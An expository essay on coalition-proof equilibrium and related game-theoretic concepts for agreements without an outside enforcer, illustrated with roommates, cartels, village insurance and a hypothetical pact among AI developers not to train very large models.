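# Coalition-proof agreements when members can make secret side deals

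## Agreements without an outside enforcer

Some agreements, including price-fixing cartels, voluntary pledges among companies and most treaties between states, have no court or police force to enforce them. The parties keep them for as long as doing so benefits them. Suppose three companies that develop advanced AI agree not to train any model above a certain size for two years. Each has decided against racing ahead alone because it lacks the computer chips and staff to get far before the other two notice and respond. But two of them have enough chips and staff between them, so they plan, without the third company's knowledge, to train the forbidden model together and split the earnings.

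Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists normally check an agreement by asking whether any one party would gain from breaking it alone. The three developers' agreement fails even though it passes that check. Game theorists have devised stricter checks, including coalition-proof equilibrium, and all of them build on a few older ideas.

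Here, a pact means any treaty or voluntary agreement that has no outside enforcer. Its parties are called members, and everyone else is a non-member.

### Binding and self-enforcing agreements

In *War and Peace*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Aumann (2005) described a game between two people, Rowena and Colin. Rowena can divide some money evenly, so that each gets 10, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and Colin gets 1. At the same time, Colin decides whether to accept the division or cancel it, and if he cancels, both get nothing. When they play once, Rowena divides greedily, and Colin accepts because he prefers 1 to 0. If they had agreed beforehand on the even split, a court could enforce that agreement, but Aumann says that without a court they cannot, for practical purposes, achieve the even split.

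An agreement is binding if an outside authority will compel the parties to keep it, and self-enforcing if they keep it without any such authority. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) explains that no outsider enforces the terms of a self-enforcing agreement, determines whether a violation took place, assesses the damage or imposes a penalty. Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and it stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of going on. Much of the trouble with secret deals arises because no neutral party determines whether a violation took place.

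Game theory has two branches that correspond roughly to this distinction. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), cooperative game theory starts from the binding agreements that players could make, and non-cooperative game theory starts from the strategies open to each player. (Neither name has anything to do with how friendly the players are.)

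### Nash equilibrium and what it leaves out

The standard check for a self-enforcing agreement comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, considered a list of strategies, one for each player, and called it an equilibrium point if each player's strategy gives that player the highest payoff available while the others' strategies stay fixed. In symbols, let s be the whole list and pᵢ(s) the payoff of player i. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if

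pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; tᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ,

where (s; tᵢ) is the same list with only player i's strategy changed.

Nash's definition of equilibrium covers only changes of strategy by one player at a time. He explicitly based his theory on "the absence of coalitions", assuming that each participant acts independently and without communication.

A game in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences paper shows that players in a Nash equilibrium may still gain by changing their choices together. Two countries each choose war or peace. If both choose peace, each gets 4. If both choose war, each gets 2. If only one chooses war, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Mutual war is a Nash equilibrium because a country that switched to peace alone would fall from 2 to 0. But if both switched, each would rise from 2 to 4. The Nash condition doesn't rule out this joint move because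 it only considers changes by one country at a time.

Nobody would regret that departure. With three players, though, two may make the same sort of move at the expense of the third, as the two developers intend to do. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) concluded more generally that when players can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments, an agreement must be a Nash equilibrium to enforce itself. That is not enough, however, because groups can often arrange plausible departures that benefit all their members.

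### Coalitions, side deals and side payments

A coalition is any group of players who can act jointly, and it may include both members and non-members of a pact. Together, its members can do things they cannot do separately. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, use the example of Ann, Bella and Carol, who must decide who will share a room that holds two. Each row below gives one person's payoff from each arrangement.

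| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

Say Ann and Bella are sharing. Bella alone can only move out, which makes her worse off. Carol alone can do nothing, because she needs somebody's consent to move in. Bella and Carol together can take a room and leave Ann out, and both gain, with Bella going from 2 to 3 and Carol from 1 to 2.

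A side deal is an arrangement like theirs, in which members of a coalition agree to depart from a pact together. Theirs needs no money, but many do, because a joint breach often helps one partner and hurts the other. If one partner would gain 5 and the other would lose 2, the second will refuse. But if the first gives the second 3, the first still gains 2 and the second gains 1. This transfer is called a side payment, and it need not be cash. Access to chips or to a market might work as well.

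When players can pass value to one another like this without losing any of it, economists say that utility is transferable. A coalition can then find a split that makes all its members better off whenever the breach raises the sum of their payoffs, no matter who collects the gains at first. Real payments usually lose some value in the transfer. A technology licence, for example, may cost the giver more than it is worth to the receiver, so some deals that would be profitable without that loss fall through.

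Nash thought it unnecessarily restrictive to assume that players can transfer utility outside the game, and suggested writing any transfers into the game itself. This is good advice when secrecy matters, because once a payment is a move in the game, one can ask who sees it.

### Repeated play

Rowena and Colin's even split fails when they meet only once. If they play every year, Colin can threaten to cancel all future divisions once Rowena divides greedily. She would then gain an extra 90 in the year she did so and lose 10 in every later year.

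Whether the threat works depends on how much she cares about later years. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the weight she gives next period's payoff relative to today's. Receiving 10 every year starting now is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, or 10/(1 − δ). Greed is worth 100 now and nothing afterwards. So Rowena keeps to the even split if 10/(1 − δ) is at least 100, which means δ must be at least 0.9. Aumann gives the same figure, saying that cooperation is impossible if a dollar next year is worth less than 90 cents to her today. A low δ can reflect impatience or doubt about whether there will be a next year, for example because a company expects a takeover.

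A cartel is also harder to sustain when it has more members. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers n identical firms that share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly the whole profit for one period, but the price war that follows leaves every firm with nothing. A firm that stays in gets 1/n of the profit every period, so the cartel holds if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is two thirds for three firms and 0.9 for ten.

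If two of the three firms undercut together, they have to split the market they take. Each gets half the profit once instead of a third of it in every period, so a δ of only one third is enough to deter them. The pair is less of a danger to this cartel than a lone cheat, because each firm could have taken the whole market without help. Joint breaches are the bigger worry where the partners can do something together that neither can do alone, such as sharing a room or training a model that needs both companies' chips.

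The punishment that the others can inflict is also limited. Take the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the Academy's version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player who defects gets at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can hold that player to exactly 1 by also defecting. The player's minmax, the least that the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible, is therefore 1. The others cannot push a member below its minmax by any threat, so they cannot keep it in a pact that gives it less than that.

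Punishing usually hurts the punisher as well. Colin gives up his 1 every time he cancels a greedy division, so he needs a reason to go through with it. In Aumann's solution, the players punish for a limited time and also punish anyone who fails to punish. He compares this to a traffic stop for speeding in which the driver doesn't offer a bribe and the policeman doesn't accept one, because each fears that the other will report him. The comparison is slightly awkward because a bribe is itself a secret side payment. If the driver and the policeman both prefer the bribe to the fine, and nobody else ever finds out, only their distrust of each other prevents it.

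### The core

Another approach is to leave out the future and look for the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition would want to upset today. An outcome is in the core if no group of players, acting on its own, can guarantee each of its members something better.

The core can be empty, meaning that under every possible arrangement some group would gain by leaving. For example, say Ann, Bella and Carol can each live alone or share with one other person. Ann would most like to share with Bella, Bella with Carol, and Carol with Ann, but each would rather share with anyone than live alone. Whichever two share, one of them would rather share with the third, who would otherwise live alone and so would agree. If all three live alone, any two would rather share.

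When utility is transferable, a division is in the core if no group could get more on its own than its members' shares add up to. Suppose three towns save 120 a year by sharing one waterworks, any two could save 90 without the third, and a town alone saves nothing. A division in the core would have to give every pair at least 90, or 270 over the three pairs. But adding up the pairs counts each town twice, and twice 120 is only 240, so under any division some pair would save more by leaving. If a pair could save only 70, an equal split of 40 each would be in the core, since every pair would get 80.

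A pact can survive even when the core is empty, because repetition can support outcomes outside the core. Ali and Liu let the three roommates choose again every month. Ann and Bella share, and everyone understands that if Bella ever shares with Carol for a month, Ann and Carol will share from then on. Bella would then get 3 for one month and 1 every month after, instead of 2 every month, which is not worth it to her if δ is at least 1/2. Carol would welcome this punishment, but that doesn't matter because the side deal needs both of them and Bella won't agree to it.

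### Four things that can be hidden

In the agreements discussed so far, everyone could see everything. When a deal is secret, at least four different things may be hidden, and a result about one may not hold for another.

Suppose the roommates' payoffs are money and δ is 0.8. Sharing a room with Carol costs Bella 3 in present value (she gets 7 instead of 10) and gains Carol 9 (she gets 14 instead of 5), so both come out ahead if Carol pays Bella 5 in advance. If everyone sees the payment, the others can still respond to it. If Carol pays less than 1, Ann leaves Bella out as before, and the payment doesn't cover Bella's loss. If Carol pays 1 or more, Ann goes back to sharing with Bella, and Carol has spent everything she gained from her month in the room. As Ali and Liu point out, public payments let later play depend on who paid whom, which can break up the coalition. If the payment is secret,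 Ann sees only that Bella and Carol shared a room, and can't tell whether Carol paid 1 or more.

Every threat described above depends on someone noticing the violation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists delay in observing others' behaviour among the things that make cooperation harder, and points to separate research on players who receive only noisy signals of what others have done. Noisy signals can also lead members to punish someone who kept the pact.

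**The identity of the partners.** Members may see that an agreement was broken without knowing who broke it. For example, a banned model might appear online anonymously. Ali and Liu assume that each period's public record shows which coalition departed. The roommates' scheme relies on this because Ann has to know whom to leave out. Members who don't know who the partners were can still punish everyone at once, but they can't set one partner against the other.

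**A party's own costs or capabilities.** Even when nobody has broken the agreement, a firm may not know a competitor's costs, and a country may not know another's arsenal or how it ranks the possible agreements. According to the Academy, Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked on this problem between 1965 and 1968 in connection with arms control negotiations. A member without this information cannot tell whether the others gain enough from the pact to keep it. Side deals may also be harder to make, because would-be partners who hide their costs from each other can fail to agree on a price.

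Whether a pact survives secret deals among its members, or between members and non-members, depends on which groups could gain by breaching it together and on whether the others would see enough, soon enough, to turn that gain into a loss. Proofs can settle this for an exactly specified game. Only experiments and the history of actual treaties and cartels can show whether people, companies and governments behave like the players in such a game.

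## Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium

Aumann's *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959, reprinted by World Scientific in 2025) introduced game theory's first formal test for joint breaches. Aumann checked every possible group of players, whereas Nash had considered only one player at a time. He called an agreement that passes this test a "strong equilibrium point", and later writers call it a "strong Nash equilibrium".

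In symbols, let K be any coalition and t_K a list of new strategies for its members. Then s is a strong Nash equilibrium if there is no K and no t_K for which

pᵢ(s; t_K) > pᵢ(s) for every player i in K,

where (s; t_K) is the list s with only K's strategies changed. K may be a single player, so every strong Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. K may also be everybody, so no other outcome can be better for all the players at once.

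Everyone outside K keeps playing as before. This assumption suits secret deals, because people who don't know about a breach can't respond to it until after it happens.

Many games have no strong Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual defection isn't strong, because both players gain by switching together to cooperation. Mutual cooperation isn't even a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting alone. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use a game of this kind to argue that Aumann's condition is too demanding. A joint promise to cooperate is little threat to mutual defection, since each player would break it at once.

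This argument assumes that the partners cannot bind themselves. If they could merge or sign an enforceable contract, the joint move would last and Aumann's condition would be the right one. But courts will rarely enforce a secret deal to break a pact, so the partners need some other reason to keep it.

### Counting only credible departures

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston kept Aumann's joint deviations but counted only those that no smaller group within the deviating coalition would credibly undo. The smaller group's change of plan must also be credible, which requires checking still smaller groups, so they defined the concept recursively, starting with one-player games. Ali and Liu restate the definition in the same steps, as does Shinohara (2020) in *A theory of coalition-proofness and its applications*.

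With one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if it gives that player the highest payoff available.

In a two-player game, a pair of strategies is coalition-proof if it is a Nash equilibrium and no other Nash equilibrium gives both players more. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if, when either player's strategy is fixed, the other player's strategy is optimal in the one-player game that remains.

In the war and peace game, mutual war is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't coalition-proof, because the two countries can agree on peace, which both prefer, and neither would then gain by returning to war. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is coalition-proof, because mutual cooperation, which both players prefer, is not a Nash equilibrium.

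In a three-player game, fixing C's strategy leaves a two-player game between A and B. Their part of the agreement must be coalition-proof in that game, meaning that it is a Nash equilibrium and no other Nash equilibrium of that game gives both of them more. The same must hold for A and C when B's strategy is fixed, and for B and C when A's is. Bernheim and colleagues call an agreement self-enforcing if it meets this condition for every pair and each player's strategy is a best response to the other two players' strategies. A self-enforcing agreement is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing agreement gives all three players more.

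The procedure is the same for n players, with every coalition smaller than the whole group checked first. The number of coalitions grows quickly, from seven with three players to 1,023 with ten, counting single players and the whole group.

"Self-enforcing" has a narrower meaning in this definition than in Telser's, where it means only that the parties keep an agreement without outside help. This report uses "subcoalition-proof" for the narrower sense, in which an agreement survives every credible departure by a smaller group of its own parties. Mutual war is subcoalition-proof, because neither country would abandon it unilaterally, but it isn't coalition-proof. "Subcoalition-proof" can also describe a side deal, whose parties may also reconsider.

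Moreno and Wooders prove that the recursive definition of a coalition-proof agreement reduces to a single condition, that no coalition, including the whole group, has a self-enforcing departure that makes all its members better off. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) notes that every strong Nash equilibrium meets this condition. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition has any departure that makes all its members better off, so none has a self-enforcing one.

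### Three developers

In the earlier example, three AI companies, A, B and C, agreed not to train very large models. Each now chooses once whether to restrain itself or race, and the payoffs depend on how many race.

| Number racing | Payoff to each racer | Payoff to each that restrains |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 |
| One | 5 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 1 |
| Three | 3 | – |

A company that races alone falls from 6 to 5, so universal restraint is a Nash equilibrium.

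Suppose A and B talk privately while C keeps to the pact. A and B each get 6 if both restrain, 5 if only one races, and 8 if both race. Restraining together and racing together are both Nash equilibria of this two-player game, and both companies prefer racing together. Once they agree to race, neither wants to back out, because it would get 5 instead of 8. The departure is credible, so universal restraint is not coalition-proof.

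Now suppose all three companies race, so each gets 3. A company that stopped alone would get 1. If two stopped together, each would get 5, but either could then get 8 by racing again while the other held back. The two face a prisoner's dilemma, so their agreement to stop isn't credible. If all three stopped, each would get 6, but any two could then break the pact as A and B did. Since no company or group has a credible deviation, universal racing is coalition-proof, although everyone would prefer universal restraint.

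No other outcome passes the test. A company racing alone would do better to restrain and get 6. If two race, the third would do better to race and get 3 than to stay out and get 1. In another Nash equilibrium, each company races with a probability of about 14% and expects about 5.7, but any two would gain by racing for certain and expecting about 7.3 each. The game has no strong Nash equilibrium, because all three companies would gain by jointly leaving the only outcome that no smaller group would leave.

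A and B plan for 8, which they would get if C kept restraining, but under the theory they end up with 3. If C knows the payoffs, it can work out that the other two have every reason to make a private deal, and it has no reason to restrain itself if it expects them to race. The coalition-proof outcome is what remains once all three companies have thought this through. A pact among less suspicious companies might last for some time, or it might end with one company badly surprised.

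### Partners who cannot trust each other

A joint project gives its partners new ways to cheat. Suppose a company that departs from the pact can either share the results with its partner, as agreed, or seize them by copying the finished model and locking the partner out. If C restrains itself, A and B face these payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B restrains | B shares | B seizes |
|---|---|---|---|
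| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **A shares** | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A seizes** | 5, 5 | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

C gets 1 when both depart. The same rules apply to any other pair, and if all three depart, each gets at most 3.

A and B would both like to share and get 8. But if A expects B to share, A can get 10 by seizing, and the same is true for B. A company that expects the other to seize does better by staying in the pact, which gives it 5 instead of 2. If it expects the other to stay, it should stay too, and get 6 instead of 5. Both companies staying in the pact is the only Nash equilibrium of the two-player game, even if they can choose at random.

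So no pair has a credible departure from universal restraint. The three together have no better outcome either, because every alternative leaves at least one of them below 6. Universal restraint is therefore coalition-proof, but it isn't strong, because A and B could get 8 each if they could trust each other.

C is protected because A and B would each gain too much by cheating the other for their side deal to hold. If the payoff from seizing from a partner who shares were 7 instead of 10, sharing would be a Nash equilibrium for A and B, and the pact would fail as it did in the original game. The pact would also fail if A bought B, because the side deal would no longer have two parties who could cheat each other.

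### Paying a reluctant partner

In the original game, both racers gained equally. Suppose instead that racing together gives A 13 and B only 3, perhaps because A has the customers. Suppose also that C has nothing to contribute to a joint project, so only a deal between A and B threatens the pact.

B now refuses to race without a side payment, because it would get 3 instead of the 6 it gets under the pact. But any payment x between 3 and 7 would leave both better off, since 13 − x and 3 + x are then both more than 6. With a payment of 5, each gets 8.

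The side deal fails whether A pays before or after B races. If A pays 5 in advance, B has the money whatever it does next. Racing then brings B another 3, while restraining brings it another 5, because everyone gets 5 when A races alone. B therefore restrains and ends with 10, while A ends with nothing. If A instead promises to pay after B races, nothing compels A to hand over 5 of its 13 once B has done so. B foresees this and restrains.

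Splitting the payment doesn't help, because what A pays in advance doesn't affect B's choice, and A will never pay the part due afterwards. The money makes the deal profitable for both but not credible. For the payment to work, the partners need something more, such as a third party they both trust to hold the money, or future business that each would lose by cheating. Anyone who treated the promised payment as certain would conclude that the pact breaks, when in this one-off game it holds.

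The order of moves matters here, so the relevant concept is perfectly coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which Bernheim and colleagues defined for games with several stages. It requires an agreement to be coalition-proof at the start and in whatever remains of the game after each stage, including in situations that nobody expects to reach. "Pay first, then race" fails at the second stage because B would rather restrain. A threat by A and B to punish C for a breach also fails if the two of them would later prefer to call it off together.

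Bernheim and Whinston's *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (1987) applied the two concepts to competing producers, to firms trying to keep newcomers out of a market, and to cooperation over a fixed number of periods. The multi-stage definition works backward from a last stage. For repeated games without one, Ali and Liu instead require that no coalition can gain by departing from the plan, whatever has happened before.

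### Games in which nothing passes

A finite two-player game always has a coalition-proof equilibrium if players may choose at random, because it has at least one Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both players. With three players, a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist.

As a simple example, suppose three people vote secretly on how to split a dollar. If two or more vote for the same split, it takes effect, and otherwise the dollar is lost. Suppose all three have agreed to vote for a split that gives the first two 50 cents each and the third nothing. The third can then offer the first a new split, with 60 cents for the first and 40 for the third. Neither will desert this deal, since going back to the old vote would leave the first with only 50 cents and the third with nothing. But the second person now gets nothing and can make a similar offer. Whatever the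 split, somebody is getting money that the other two could take and divide between them.

Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, modifies this game by having an outside body promise each player $100 if all three vote for splits that give everyone at least a quarter of the dollar. Almost anyone would expect the players to do so, since they have so little to gain by taking a larger share of the dollar. Yet the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium, so the concept makes no prediction. Ambrus argues that such failures cast doubt on the concept's predictions in other games too. His alternative lets groups agree only on what they will avoid doing, instead of requiring players to settle on one exact plan. In this game, they avoid any split that gives someone less than a quarter.

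Moreno and Wooders describe a second example, which doesn't involve dividing anything. Three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, players 1 and 2 show the same face and player 3 shows the other. Neither player 1 nor player 2 can gain by switching alone, but if both switch, they match player 3 and win. In the third, everyone chooses at random, and players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. If they both show heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and break even on average. Each of these joint moves is credible, so none of the three equilibria is coalition-proof.

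Players 1 and 2 would do best to agree privately on a common random choice, and this game has an equilibrium if such agreements are allowed. Even then, some games have no equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders give a three-player example, taken from Ezra Einy and Peleg, in which the player who gets the least can always find a partner for a credible deviation. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proves a similar negative result for a still looser kind of coordinated agreement, using a game in which three players divide five coins.

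Non-existence is a problem for a pact of the kind under study. In the dollar game, it means that any plan the players settle on leaves some pair with a credible reason to change it. The players will still vote, but non-existence doesn't predict how.

### Games in which something does

Several conditions guarantee that a coalition-proof equilibrium exists, and they help to identify when side deals are a danger. Moreno and Wooders remove every strictly dominated strategy, which is one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. They then remove any strategies that have become dominated in what remains, and repeat until none are dominated. If one remaining outcome is at least as good for every player as every other remaining outcome, it is coalition-proof.

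This works because a group's credible plan cannot include a dominated strategy. The member who was supposed to play it would switch to a better one. Any credible group departure therefore leads to an outcome that survived the removals, and none of those outcomes is an improvement.

In the original three-developer game, no strategy is dominated and no outcome is best for everyone, because two racers get 8 each and universal restraint gives each developer 6. If two racers got 5.9 each instead, universal restraint would be best for all three and the pact would be safe.

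Moreno and Wooders discuss results by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts on games with strategic complementarities, in which each player wants to do more of something when the others do more of it. If such a game has only one Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium is coalition-proof. If it has several and every player is always harmed when others do more, the equilibrium with the least activity is coalition-proof.

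The three developers come close to this last case. Each wants to race once another does, and racing harms those who restrain. But a second racer raises the first one's payoff from 5 to 8, and this one benefit is enough to break the pact. When a breach hurts everyone else, including other violators, members have no reason to coordinate their breaches, so the pacts to worry about are those in which one breach makes another more profitable.

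Federico Quartieri and Shinohara proved a different result for games in which players want to do less when others do more. Suppose neighbours each decide how much to pay towards a flood wall. Each benefits from what the others pay, and wants to pay less when they pay more. In games of this kind, every Nash equilibrium in which players don't randomise is coalition-proof.

Shinohara uses similar reasoning for a related result. Suppose some neighbours leave a Nash equilibrium together and all gain. Each member of the group was already doing as well as possible given what the others paid in total, so each can gain only if that total rises. Somebody in the group must therefore be paying more than before. But the others' total has risen for that person too, so they would now rather pay no more than before, which means the joint departure isn't credible.

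This guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but the neighbours may still end up with too low a wall. The same condition that prevents harmful side deals also prevents a beneficial agreement to pay more. Standard models of firms choosing how much to produce belong to the same class, except that the agreement prevented is one to cut production.

A coalition-proof agreement can also be quite fragile. In an example of Shinohara's, two players get 3 each if both keep to an agreement. If one departs alone, that player still gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both depart, each gets 2. The agreement is coalition-proof because nobody gains by departing. But a player loses nothing by departing if the other stays, and gets 2 instead of 1 if the other departs, so even a small doubt about the other player is enough reason to depart.

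### Only smaller groups may reconsider

When A and B make a side deal, coalition-proofness allows only A or B to undo it, and neither can do so together with C. Chakravorti and Kahn (1991), in *Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, call this restriction nestedness. They trace the objection to a remark by Ehud Kalai, reported by Joseph Greenberg, that people who have left an agreement can also persuade others who haven't left it to join them in something new.

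The three-roommate example shows what the restriction leaves out. Ann and Bella are about to share, but Bella and Carol secretly agree to share instead. Both would gain, and neither would then choose to live alone, so the deal counts as credible. But Carol would prefer to live with Ann, which would give her 3, and Ann would rather live with Carol than alone. If Carol leaves Bella for Ann, Bella ends up alone with 1, when she could have had 2 by staying with Ann, so a cautious Bella might turn Carol down.

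Chakravorti and Kahn also explain that Bernheim and colleagues imposed the restriction because of secrecy. Suppose Carol tells Ann that Bella is about to leave and proposes that she and Ann become roommates. Ann can't see the deal between Carol and Bella. If Carol is lying, Ann would give up a roommate worth 3 to her for one worth 2, and Carol has a motive to lie because Ann is her favourite roommate. Members of the original coalition don't have this problem, since they all know what they agreed.

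There is also a mathematical reason: a chain of ever smaller groups must stop, at the latest with a single player, but it may go on forever if outsiders can join. For example, after Carol goes back to Ann, Bella can win Ann back, since Ann likes Bella best, and then everyone is where they started. The step-by-step definition then fails because it has no smallest case to build on.

Ambrus calls the limit on who may deal with whom debatable, and Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, describe the same limit as the most important restrictive assumption in their model. It is hard to say in general which way this limit biases the answer. A new partner may tempt someone out of a side deal, which helps the pact, but a further offer may then break up the new partnership and restore the threat. Chakravorti and Kahn note that allowing more kinds of departure can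 make an agreement either easier or harder to upset, depending on the length of the chain of departures.

The restriction makes no difference for the original three developers if C can offer only its own choice of strategy. A and B get 8 each when they race together, the most that anyone can get, so neither would leave the other for C. But if C could pay, it would have reason to try. If B went back to restraint while A raced, all three would get 5, so C would gain 4 and B would lose 3. A payment of 3.5 from C to B would leave both better off, provided that C learned of the plan in time and B kept its word once paid. Chakravorti and Kahn, and Greenberg before them, proposed concepts that let outsiders take part in this way.

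### The term "subcoalition-proof"

The idea of testing a group against its own smaller groups has spread well beyond the original papers, often under other names. Genicot and Ray apply it to villagers who insure one another informally. Each villager's income is high or low in each period, and those with high incomes are supposed to give some of their income to the rest. In earlier models, a villager with a high income could refuse to pay, but only alone and by going without insurance from then on. Genicot and Ray let several villagers refuse together and then insure one another.

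A group of villagers with high incomes threatens an arrangement only if the group would itself be stable. An arrangement for n people is stable if, whenever k of them have high incomes, paying is at least as good for them as keeping the money and forming a stable group of any size up to k. As in the definition of Bernheim and colleagues, the calculation starts with one person and moves on to larger groups.

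When groups can leave together, only a finite number of group sizes can be stable, however large the village, whereas when only individuals can leave, larger groups are always at least as easy to sustain as smaller ones. Genicot and Ray illustrate the reason with a village of three, in which a greater need for insurance can leave people with less of it. They measure this need by how much more an extra unit of income is worth to a villager in a bad period than in a good one. When it is worth 72% more, three people can sustain an arrangement but two cannot. When it is worth about 164% more, two people can sustain one, so the group of three breaks up. At about 266%, both sizes are stable.

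Genicot and Ray call such arrangements "self-enforcing" and such groups "stable", and say that their approach is closely connected to coalition-proof equilibrium. Later work on the same subject uses the term "coalition-proof" itself. *Group Size and the Efficiency of Informal Risk Sharing* (Fitzsimons, Malde and Vera-Hernández, 2017) uses it for arrangements that must survive credible departures by groups of households. Bold's *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* uses it for contracts in which payments can depend on the whole history of incomes.

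"Subcoalition-proof" doesn't appear to have an agreed definition. As defined here, the departing groups must themselves be stable and may not recruit outsiders, and a joint move by the whole group to something better doesn't count. Other sources may differ on any of these points.

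## Side deals with parties outside the pact

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, sign a pact, and a data-centre company, D, does not. D is an outsider to the pact. If A and D then make a side deal, B is an outsider to that deal, although B belongs to the pact.

Coalition-proofness handles side deals with outsiders well, provided the game includes those outsiders as players. Member A can then deviate with outsider D as easily as with member B. An analyst who leaves D out will miss the deal. Outsiders are easy to leave out because a treaty lists its parties but not the companies that might offer them a side deal.

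Parties outside the side deal are harder to handle because of the nestedness restriction. Under this restriction, once A and D leave the pact together, neither may make a new deal with B. This can make an unstable side deal count as credible, as in the roommates example. It can also make a pact count as coalition-proof when a chain of side deals would break it.

### A chain of two deals

Suppose the pact forbids very large models, and D owns the only machines that could train one. A has the skill to use them. B can't train such a model alone but has data that would improve A's model, and C has no use for the machines. If A is D's only customer, D can copy the finished model and sell it. If B's engineers also work on the project, they would catch D copying the model and the project would collapse.

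| What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the pact | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| A trains at D | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A trains at D, and D copies the model | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A and B train at D | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A and B train at D, and D tries to copy | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In every other case, nobody produces a model. A developer that prepared to train gets 4, D gets 1 if it prepared its machines, and everyone else gets the same as under the pact.

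The pact is coalition-proof. No single player gains by leaving it. A and D would both gain if A trained at D, but their side deal isn't credible because D would then copy the model to get 4 instead of 3, leaving A with nothing. B and C already get the most they can, so neither would gain by joining a side deal. For example, B would refuse to leave with A and D because its payoff would fall from 6 to 4.

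If D can talk to B after A has moved in, B has a reason to join, since it is down to 2 and would get 4 by joining. D would get 5 from hosting both developers, more than the 4 it could make by copying. So B joins, D doesn't copy, and A ends up with 8. Nobody then wants to undo the arrangement, because A and D have the most they can get and B would fall back to 2 by leaving. B would have preferred the pact, but by then A and D have no reason to return to it.

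Only D's betrayal of A protected the pact, and D's second deal removes D's reason to betray A. Coalition-proofness does not account for this because B isn't part of the coalition of A and D. Checking the larger group of A, B and D doesn't help either, because B joins only after A and D have made it worse off.

If this happens in secret, D has to persuade B that A has already left. B can reasonably believe it, because hosting B without A would reduce D's payoff from 2 to 1. When the person making the approach has a motive to lie, as Carol did, Chakravorti and Kahn make the newcomer cautious. According to *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium* (Xue 1999), their rule is that a newcomer who can't see the earlier deal joins only if anything the new group might do to hurt the newcomer would also hurt one of those who made the approach.

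### Agreements that can only break up

Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, imagine all the players starting in one negotiating room. Any group can leave permanently for a room of its own. People in the same room can sign binding agreements, while each room acts independently, doing the best it can given what the others do. Before leaving, a group works out what would happen next, including whether it or the people left behind would split further.

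This adds foresight about how everyone else will react, which coalition-proofness lacks. It keeps the rule that a group that has left can't make agreements with anyone outside the group.

In the four-player example, A and D can leave together and sign a contract that stops D from copying. B then does better by joining them than by staying at 2. The two leavers end up with 8 and 5, so the pact fails. But this assumes that D starts in the same room as the three developers. If D starts in another room, A and D can never make an agreement, and the pact survives. Whether the pact survives therefore depends on where the analyst puts the non-member, which is an uncomfortable choice when the non-member is the main threat.

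The other difficulty is that A and D may not be able to make a binding contract. Ray and Vohra say that their concept applies only where binding agreements are possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, it therefore selects mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. A and D might be able to sign an enforceable contract if D's country has no objection to the model, but they probably can't if the deal is illegal or has to stay secret.

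Members may fail to agree even when they can bind themselves. In Ray and Vohra's three-player game, each player gets 2.6 if all three act separately. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the one who leaves gets 3.7 and the others get 2.7 each. Any agreement among all three gives at least one player less than 3.7. That player leaves, knowing that the other two will stay together because 2.7 is more than 2.6. Yet some agreement would give all three more than they get after the breakdown. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that the players might then negotiate again and that their model ignores this, but they add that someone might object to the new agreement too.

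They also apply the concept to identical firms choosing how much to produce. With five, six, seven or eight firms, every outcome wastes some of the profit they could have made together. With fewer than five firms, or with nine, they can reach an agreement that wastes none. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, add a rule for how each group divides its gains, but still build the theory from groups that break away from larger ones.

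### Open negotiation with foresight

In Xue's model, a group can announce before play begins what it will do if everyone else sticks to the current plan. Any other group, not just a subgroup of the first, can then announce its own change, and so on until nobody wants to object. Announcements aren't binding, so only a Nash equilibrium can be a final agreement. Each group judges its objection only by the final agreement it will lead to.

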